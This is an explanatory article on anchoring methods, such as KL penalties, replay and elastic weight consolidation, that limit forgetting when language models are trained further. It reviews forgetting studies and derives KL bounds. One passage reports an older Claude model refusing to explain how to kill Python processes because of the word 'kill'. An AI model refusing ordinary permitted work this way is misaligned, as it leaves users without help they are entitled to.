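# Anchoring techniques that keep continued training close to a pretrained model

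## What continued training changes and what an anchor holds in place

Anchoring techniques keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself while developers train it further. Developers need them because training a model to improve at one thing can make it worse at others. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) report that training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data slightly raised its scores on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro for factual knowledge (+0.4%) and IFEval for instruction following (+0.7%). The model's multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, which a developer running only those two tests would have missed.

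The reference model is the frozen copy that developers compare the new model against, usually the checkpoint (the saved weights) from just before the new training began. An anchor is any term in the training objective, or any training data, that they add to keep the new model close to the reference. Drift is how far the model has moved from the reference, in its outputs or its weights. Forgetting is a narrower term for the loss of an ability or behaviour that the reference model had and that the new training was not meant to remove.

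### How a language model comes by its behaviour

A language model is a conditional probability distribution. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this definition, which for a text of T tokens reads

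$$\rho(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before the one at position t.

A program generates text by drawing one token from the distribution, appending it and repeating. At this level, what people call a model's knowledge or manners is a pattern in these probabilities.

During pretraining, an optimiser adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

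In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is still next-token prediction, but the text is now a prompt followed by the desired answer. This stage teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in the example answers, and the model generates no text of its own during training.

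In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a scoring function rates them, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Training on outputs the model has just produced is called on-policy training. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic checker that marks a mathematical answer right or wrong. Developers run these stages in sequence, which they call post-training, and the sequence keeps getting longer. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes it as a pipeline in which one or more reward-based stages follow supervised fine-tuning, and developers then keep revising the deployed model through successive versions.

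### Why training on one task alters others

A network uses the same weights for every task it performs. When training moves to a new task, the loss covers only the new examples, so the optimiser changes weights to lower it even if earlier tasks depend on them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attribute forgetting to this process, in which weights that matter for task A change to meet the objectives of task B.

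Small networks can lose what they have learned very quickly. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that made the problem famous. They trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 sums involving two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by trial 15. French stresses that the shared weights that cause this forgetting also let a network generalise, so removing the sharing would harm generalisation.

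Large language models mostly forget less than that. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their own starting checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They found that current training practice mostly causes low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. An early result may explain some of the difference. French cites work from 1993 in which interference disappeared once a network had first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain. Pretraining on text looks like a much larger version of this, though applying the result from those toy networks to modern models is a guess.

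Studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. Harmon and colleagues generally saw less forgetting in larger models, Thede and colleagues saw no consistent dependence on size, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a study in which forgetting worsened between one and seven billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a wrong answer after training does not prove that the model has lost the fact, since it may still hold the fact but fail to produce it under the test's prompt. They apply this caution to their own results.

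### What there is to preserve

The prior is the original model's default behavior wherever the new training supplies no signal. It has several parts, and continued training can change some while leaving others intact.

Continued training can change a model's knowledge and skills, such as facts, arithmetic, translation and writing code. It can also change the model's dispositions, which are what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as refusing a dangerous request, admitting uncertainty or keeping an answer short. Thede and colleagues test what a model can do under ideal prompting separately from what it does by default, and use a further group of tests to measure how reliably it follows instructions and formats. A model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry but stop refusing to help make a poison, and a chemistry exam would not detect the change.

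Loss of variety in outputs is the easiest change to overlook, because a model's scores can rise while it happens. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) discusses models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Their first answer is correct more often than before, but the chance that at least one of many sampled answers is correct can drop below the base model's. The reward does not discourage this, because a model that always repeats one correct solution gets the same reward as one that spreads its answers over every correct solution.

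What an anchor preserves also depends on which model serves as the reference. A raw pretrained model has breadth and variety, but it also tends to ramble and has no trained refusals to preserve. An aligned model, already fine-tuned for helpfulness and safety, has those refusals but has lost whatever the earlier stages degraded. Lambert reports that the reference today is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Companies that adapt someone else's finished model also start from an instruction-tuned one, which is why Thede and colleagues ran all their experiments on such models.

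An anchor also preserves the reference model's faults. Lambert recalls that Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, declined to explain how to kill Python processes on a server, apparently because of the word "kill". If that model were the reference, an anchor would preserve this silly refusal as strongly as the sensible ones.

### Measuring closeness with KL divergence

Most output anchors measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

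$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

Take a prompt with two possible outcomes, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses 99% of the time. After further training, the new model refuses 50% of the time. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's outputs:

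$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs:

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

The same change in behaviour measures two and a half times as large in one direction as in the other. If the reference model instead refused half the time and the new model refuses 99% of the time, the two figures swap, so reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a model heavily for taking up something the reference almost never did, but lightly for dropping something the reference often did. If the new model stops complying altogether, reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, while forward KL becomes infinite.

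The gap between the two directions also matters beyond toy cases. Dymetman takes as a target the base model restricted to its correct answers. A model that gives wrong answers any probability is infinitely far from this target in one direction but can be arbitrarily close in the other.

The divergence for a whole answer adds up over its tokens. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their models at 10 nats from its reference on 24-token continuations. At that distance, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference, which is a factor of roughly 1.5 per token.

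### Three places to attach an anchor

A developer can apply an anchor to the model's outputs, its training data or its weights. Each adds a second term to the new loss.

Output anchoring penalises divergence from the reference model on a chosen set of anchor inputs, written x here:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

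The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the trained model $\pi_\theta$ for diverging from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weights can change freely as long as the model's behaviour stays close to the reference's on the inputs where the KL is computed.

Replay mixes in data from an earlier training stage, or a stand-in for it:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \gamma\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

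It runs without a reference model but requires the data, which a firm adapting a third party's model rarely has.

Weight anchoring penalises movement of the weights themselves. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref},i})^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates, by way of the Fisher information, how much weight i matters to the earlier data. Once a developer has those estimates, training can proceed without any old inputs. The weak point is that closeness in weights only stands in for closeness in behaviour. French describes "weight cliffs", regions where a very small step in the weights radically disrupts what the network had learned.

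All three involve the same tradeoff. The anchor has no effect when its coefficient is zero, and as the coefficient grows without limit, training returns the reference model and learns nothing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed the problem with too strong an anchor on a series of image-recognition tasks. When they anchored every weight equally, the network kept much more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. Anchoring each weight in proportion to its importance let the network do both.

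Their explanation was that a large network has many weight settings that solve a task equally well, so one that solves the new task probably lies near the old solution. How much anchoring hinders new learning depends largely on whether such a nearby solution exists, as it seems to for small image benchmarks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and found that networks forgot much less with EWC than with plain training and learned new tasks only slightly more slowly. In language models, however, Thede and colleagues found that regularising the whole model reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the gains from the new training.

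### Where the techniques came from

Replay is the oldest of the three. By the early 1990s several researchers had tried mixing previously learned items in with new ones, and every variant reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a method for when the old items are no longer available. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and trained the network on those pairs alongside the new material. French judges these "pseudopatterns" effective, though less so than the real data. The method is a forerunner of output anchoring because it trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs.

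The KL penalty has a separate origin in optimal control, where researchers in the 2000s studied agents that maximise a reward but are penalised for each departure from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to tuning sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior policy, and used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that obeyed rules of music theory. By the end of training, a comparison model trained on the rules alone wrote notes to which the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes chosen at random from the 38 possible. The anchored models stayed closer to the original throughout, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network.

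Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the same control to GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Their modified reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

and its best possible solution is the reference distribution reweighted towards high-reward answers. They gave the penalty several jobs. It encouraged variety, and it kept the model in the region where the reward model's scores still meant something. In the style tasks it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters were judging only style. Letting the model drift further bought more reward and less natural text.

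Lambert finds that, as of 2026, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback include a penalty of this kind. There is less agreement on using it to train long chains of reasoning, and Dymetman notes that some recent work there drops it as needlessly conservative.

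## Measuring how far the model has moved and what it has lost

Whether a developer can safely drop the KL penalty depends on how much the model would forget without it. To find out, the developer needs a list of what the model must retain and, for each item, a test that would reveal its loss. It is better to write the list before training begins, because a list written afterwards is likely to favour whatever survived.

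### Deciding what must survive

The abilities a model acquired last seem to be most at risk. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) trained four post-trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on documents containing new facts, then tested them on seven general benchmarks. Scores fell most in instruction following, mathematics and coding, where post-training had raised them most. The correlation between the gains from post-training and the losses from the new training was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the models, and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B.

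A developer can therefore order the list with little effort by scoring the base and post-trained checkpoints on the same tests and putting the widest gaps at the top. Refusals belong near the top too, because they also come from post-training. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) included two safety benchmarks among its tests for forgetting because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour.

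Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state, but their results only partly support this. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% on instruction following as a base model and 85% after post-training. Training on new documents lowered that to 68%, still far above the base score. For Qwen3-8B, post-training had lowered scores on three benchmarks, with large falls on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. Training on synthetic news then raised BIG-Bench Hard from 47% to 54%, closer to the base model's 57%, but lowered MMLU-Pro from 35% to 27%, further from the base model's 47%. The gap between the base and post-trained checkpoints is therefore a good guide to where losses will occur, but not to their size.

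Developers also need to set the test conditions in advance. When Padmanabhan and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning before answering, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 35% to 11%, a larger change than any of their training runs caused on that benchmark. If the prompt template or sampling settings differ between the measurements before and after training, a developer can easily mistake the resulting change in score for forgetting.

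### Comparing methods at equal new-task performance

A forgetting score means little without the matching score on the new task, because a model that has learned nothing has also forgotten nothing. Researchers therefore plot each training run as a point, with new-task performance on one axis and performance on earlier tasks on the other. The learning-forgetting frontier is the upper edge of that cloud. If run h scores N(h) on the new task and P(h) on the earlier ones, the frontier at level n is

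$$F(n) = \max\{\,P(h) : N(h) \ge n\,\}$$

A method's frontier at performance level n is the most it can retain while still reaching n on the new task. One method beats another if its frontier is higher at the level the developer needs.

Results from Padmanabhan and colleagues show how much this can change a conclusion. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,000 synthetic news passages using several methods, including LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. All figures are percentages.

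| Model | New facts | Instructions | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate chosen for the new task | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |

In this case, LoRA's apparent advantage over the second row as an anchor came from learning less. Ordinary fine-tuning at another learning rate, shown in the last row, learned slightly more than LoRA and also kept slightly more.

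Tracing a frontier takes many runs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of models per comparison, kept those within two accuracy points of the frontier and fitted an exponential curve through them. A method tried with more settings has more chances to land a good point, so each method should get a search of similar size. It takes fewer runs to limit how much the model may lose and compare the gains. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this for their last row. They allowed a fall of about five points on each of the three vulnerable benchmarks and picked the run that learned most within that limit. This approach may also suit a developer with a release threshold better.

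### The worst-k curve

The vertical axis of a frontier is usually an average over benchmarks, and an average can hide a collapse. Chen and colleagues, for example, fold their two safety benchmarks into one mean with mathematics and the other tests. The worst-k curve guards against this. For each of m benchmarks, compute the relative change from the reference score to the new one, and sort the changes from worst to best, so that $d_{(1)}$ is the most damaged. Then

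$$W(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_{(i)}$$

and the curve plots W(k) for every k from 1 to m. At k = 1 it gives the single worst loss, and at k = m it gives the ordinary average. The curve can never fall as k grows, because each step adds a benchmark that did no worse than those already counted.

Take five invented benchmarks on which the reference model scores 50 each.

| Benchmark | New score | Relative change | k | W(k) |
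|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 30 | −40% | 1 | −40% |
| Mathematics | 53 | +6% | 2 | −17% |
| General knowledge | 54 | +8% | 3 | −8.7% |
| Code | 55 | +10% | 4 | −4% |
| Translation | 58 | +16% | 5 | 0% |

The average is still exactly 50, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had not changed. An unchanged model's curve would be flat at zero, but this one starts at −40%.

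Similarly, in one run, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on biomedical documents with a KL penalty. The average relative change over seven benchmarks works out at about +1%, because a 24% rise on a test of reasoning about stories cancelled out a 17% fall in mathematics. The worst-k curve starts at −17%, is at −10% for k = 2 and turns positive only at the last step.

The left end of the curve is the most useful part but also the noisiest, because a few of twenty benchmarks will fall by chance and those appear there. HumanEval, a coding test, has only 164 problems, so a score near 79% has a standard error of about three points. Resampling the questions and recomputing the curve shows how far W(1) would fall with no real change.

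Multiple-choice tests have a different defect, because guessing can hide what a model has lost. Qwen 2.5 7B scores 30% on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. If training wiped out everything it knew about science, it would still score 25% by guessing, a relative change of only −17%. It is best to leave tests off the list if the reference model barely beats chance on them.

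### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning, with no anchor

To judge what an anchor adds, a developer needs to know how much a model forgets without one, which depends heavily on the kind of training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calling software tools. Both methods used the same prompts. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL term. For supervised fine-tuning they took worked answers from stronger models for two of the tasks (DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry) and kept only the correct ones.

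The experiments measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and code. As the reinforcement-learning runs improved on the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly moved. The supervised runs improved on the new task only as their benchmark scores fell, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop. This happened even though more settings were tried for the supervised runs, which should have helped them. Repeating the supervised chemistry runs at 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same trade-off. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers, showed the same gap between the two methods.

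Chen and colleagues found much the same with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall on the tasks they did not train on, so a negative loss is an improvement. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
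|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On general knowledge and Countdown, GRPO learned more and lost less, so it did better, and the runs don't need to be matched to show this. On instruction following, the supervised run learned more, and a fair comparison would need a frontier of learning against forgetting. Before training on Countdown, this model's answers beat GPT-4's in 42% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that to zero, while GRPO left it at 42%.

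Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 in their GRPO runs. When they removed it, the balance of gain and loss stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. In most of these settings, reinforcement learning caused little forgetting even without an anchor.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own current answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry task. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, and it behaved like GRPO. The other used wrong answers as negative examples but took all its answers from elsewhere, and it forgot the way supervised fine-tuning does. Training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) therefore seems to be what limits forgetting.

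Forgetting also depends on how recently the training data was generated. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training prompts once at the start, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers. The models still forgot a great deal. When they generated new answers at the start of every epoch, they forgot little or nothing, and their accuracy on the new task matched or beat that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Sampling once per epoch takes considerably less compute than sampling at every step.

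### Whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting

Running a full set of benchmarks on every checkpoint is expensive, and no set covers everything. Shenfeld and colleagues propose a shortcut. They claim that one quantity, the forward KL between the reference model and the trained model on the new task's prompts, predicts how much the model has forgotten about other tasks:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

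where f is some increasing curve. If this held generally, a developer could monitor forgetting without any old data, or even a list of old tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem, because testing the claim takes thousands of runs. The researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and items of clothing. For the digits, any answer of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothes. The design mimics language tasks, where many different answers can be fully correct.

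They continued training in five ways, with about 500 runs each. Two used GRPO, one with a KL penalty and one without. Two used supervised labels that someone might plausibly pick, such as calling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The fifth used an "oracle", the fully correct labelling closest in KL to the reference model. The oracle keeps the reference model's probabilities for the labels of the right parity and rescales them to sum to one.

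The reference network had learned to give each of the five even labels a probability of about 0.2 for a picture of a 4. The rule that every even digit is 0 and the oracle are both perfectly correct on the new task. The rule puts all the probability on one label, which gives a reverse KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, whereas the oracle requires almost no change from the reference network.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL, the runs fell on a single curve whatever the training method, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance. The two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both fell on this curve. Models trained on the oracle labels forgot less than those trained with GRPO, which is the paper's strongest evidence because it shows that supervised training can beat reinforcement learning when its target is close enough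 to the original model. Supervised training on labels from a GRPO-trained network matched GRPO's trade-off.

Other candidates did worse on the same runs. Reverse KL reached 0.93, total variation distance 0.80, and changes in the network's internal activations about 0.5. Distances between the weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, and weighting them by Fisher information, as EWC does, got no higher than 0.58.

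The fit dropped from 0.96 in the toy image experiment to 0.71 in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Lambert repeats the 0.96 in his textbook without mentioning that it comes from the toy experiment. Even 0.71 may overstate how well KL predicts forgetting. If the reinforcement-learning runs all have low KL and low forgetting and the supervised runs all have high KL and high forgetting, a curve through both groups will fit well even if KL doesn't predict which runs within either group forget more.

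### Evidence against a general law

Chen and colleagues checked the claim on their own 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, estimating the same forward KL from 100 evaluation examples. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between this KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variance in forgetting.

Some runs break the pattern badly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks. The same model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 34.9 and lost less than one point. This is probably partly because KL is summed over tokens, so a task that calls for long answers will produce a larger total for the same shift per token. Some of the Countdown figures run to several hundred nats.

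Comparing runs on the same task avoids most of that problem, and the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues report six pairings of model and task. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four. This is what one would expect if the good overall fit between KL and forgetting came from the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

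In a further check limited to supervised methods, Padmanabhan and colleagues correlated KL per token on the training documents with drops in instruction-following and mathematics performance, for two models and two sets of documents. On the synthetic news, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, and the lowest was −0.55.

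Each of those correlations comes from only six runs, as the researchers caution. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight comes close. These results cannot refute the law, but they don't support it in this setting either. KL should also be expected to do poorly here because the documents contain facts that the model is supposed to learn, and a model that learns them well must diverge from the reference on those tokens. KL on the training text therefore doesn't separate the change the developer wanted from the change that does harm.

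Together, the studies support a weaker claim than Shenfeld and colleagues make. Large differences in KL on the same task usually go with large differences in forgetting, but small differences in KL are a poor guide to forgetting. None of the studies tested models above 14 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a model's movement on one task should damage its performance on others.

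### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

The argument that reinforcement learning prefers nearby solutions does not depend on the forgetting law, and it rests on a short piece of algebra. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, S the set of correct answers, and p(S) the probability that the model gives one of them. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

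$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every q, so the closest such distribution makes the first term zero. That distribution is $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$, the model's own correct answers in their original proportions. The distance to it is −ln p(S), which is 0.69 nats if the model is already right half the time and 4.6 nats if it is right once in a hundred. The model has to move further to succeed on an unfamiliar task, and reinforcement learning can cause severe forgetting there, as a later section describes.

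With a right-or-wrong reward, each step of reinforcement learning samples from the current model and makes the correct samples more likely, which moves the model towards the nearest fully correct distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point, provided the distributions the model can represent form an exponential family. Neural networks generally do not meet that condition, as the researchers acknowledge, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee this result in a real run. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, because it trains the model towards whatever example answers it is given.

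One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with this account. A model's own correct answers, collected once before training, are samples from exactly the nearest distribution that the algebra identifies, so fine-tuning on them should do almost no harm. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on general knowledge, reached a KL of 39 and lost 35 points elsewhere, whereas under GRPO it reached a KL of 4 and lost 0.3 points. Training towards a nearby distribution is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. Perhaps repeated passes over a fixed file, with at most five answers per prompt, make those particular answers ever more probable, so that the model overshoots the distribution they came from. Fresh samples would correct the overshoot, which would fit the finding that regenerating the data each epoch removes most of the forgetting, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

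Chen and colleagues explain the mechanism differently. They model the policy as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and compare two ways of fitting it to a target. (The KL here is between the model and the target, and doesn't involve the reference model.) Imitating samples from the target, as supervised fine-tuning does, drew probability away from the old curve and reduced its overlap with the target by 0.12. Training on the model's own samples moved the new curve into place and left the old one nearly intact. With a single bell curve the ranking reversed, and imitation forgot slightly less (0.64 against 0.70). The explanation therefore depends on pretrained models already having separate "modes" for separate tasks, which is plausible but is an assumption of the simulation.

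Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, add a bound on how far a single update can go. Take a distribution and reweight it towards high reward, multiplying each answer's probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward, and rescaling. Call the result $\tilde q$. If one update fits the model to $\tilde q$ and the step is small, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) \le (1 + o(1))\;\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

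In words, the model moves no further than the distance to its reweighted target, up to a correction that vanishes for small steps.

Many recent recipes have no KL term, and for these Zhu and colleagues rely on clipping to bound the KL. Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If every ratio stays in that range, the KL for one step is at most −ln(1 − ε) per token. This bound is loose, since with ε = 0.2 it allows 0.22 nats per token, or more than 200 nats for a thousand-token answer. They show that the bound shrinks to the order of ε² for small steps, and they observed that the KL stayed bounded in a training run without a penalty.

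These bounds help explain why reinforcement learning drifts slowly, but they limit only the distance from one step to the next, so the distance from the reference model can keep growing. For small moves, KL rises with the square of the distance travelled in the weights, so a hundred equal steps in the same direction produce about ten thousand times the KL of one step. Unlike clipping, a KL penalty against a frozen reference limits the total distance from it.

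### What a low KL reading allows a developer to conclude

On the prompts where the developer measures it, KL does give a guarantee. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of answer A, such as a refusal, can change by at most

$$\big|\pi_\theta(A \mid x) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is for the whole answer, in either direction. At 0.02 nats, no behaviour on that prompt has become more than ten percentage points more or less likely. At 2 nats the right-hand side reaches 1 and the guarantee is empty. The six GRPO runs that Chen and colleagues measured ranged from 0.4 to 71 nats, so most successful training ends well outside the useful range.

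Averaging the KL over prompts weakens the guarantee further. In the earlier example, the model went from refusing 99% of the time to refusing 50% of the time, at a forward KL of 0.64 nats. If that happens on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average KL is 0.0006 nats, too small to notice on a training chart. A developer who cares about such prompts has to measure them separately.

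A low KL does not guarantee anything about prompts outside the new task. The forgetting law is a correlation and can fail, as it did in the Qwen run that lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. A model's outputs can also stay the same while the circuits that produce them change, which a later section discusses. The benchmarks are therefore still needed before release, even when the KL is low.

KL is more useful for deciding when to run the tests. A developer can score a few checkpoints on the full list of tests, plot the worst-k results against KL, then use KL to monitor the checkpoints in between. A jump in KL is a reason to stop and test. KL values are comparable across checkpoints only if the prompts, the direction of the KL, and whether it is measured per token or over the whole answer stay the same.

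Reinforcement-learning software normally reports reverse KL, which is computed on the trained model's own samples. Forgetting often means dropping an old behaviour, which raises reverse KL only slightly, so forward KL is worth measuring too, and doing so takes little extra work. The developer generates one set of answers from the reference model before training, stores them with their probabilities, and has each checkpoint score the same answers.

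## Setting up a KL penalty in reinforcement learning

A KL penalty discourages drift from the pretrained model during training. Its effect is unusually clear in theory because the optimal solution has a simple formula. Most of the difficulty is in the code, where several common ways of writing the penalty optimise a different objective.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for answer y. The developer wants the policy π, meaning the model's distribution over answers, that maximises

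$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Since r(y) equals $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two terms combine into one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

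$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z is the same for every policy and KL is never negative, so J is highest when the last term is zero, which happens only at π = π\*. The optimal policy π\* is therefore the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

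Dymetman and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) both use this identity and cite 2022 work by Korbak and colleagues. The identity means that training with a KL penalty amounts to fitting the model to a fixed target, π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this target as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood of the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to single steps within an answer, using a step's value divided by β as its log-likelihood.

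The formula also shows what the penalty preserves. For any two answers,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\; e^{(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and they keep the relative probability they had under the reference model. For example, if the reference model writes one correct proof three times as often as another and both get the same reward, the ratio stays three to one.

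Training with a KL penalty can still change traits that the reward ignores. Suppose the reference model answers half the time in French, with 10% accuracy, and half the time in English, with 30% accuracy. Correct French answers then make up 5% of all answers, and correct English answers make up 15%. With a very small β, the optimal policy keeps only correct answers, so the share of French falls from 50% to 25%, even though the reward does not depend on language.

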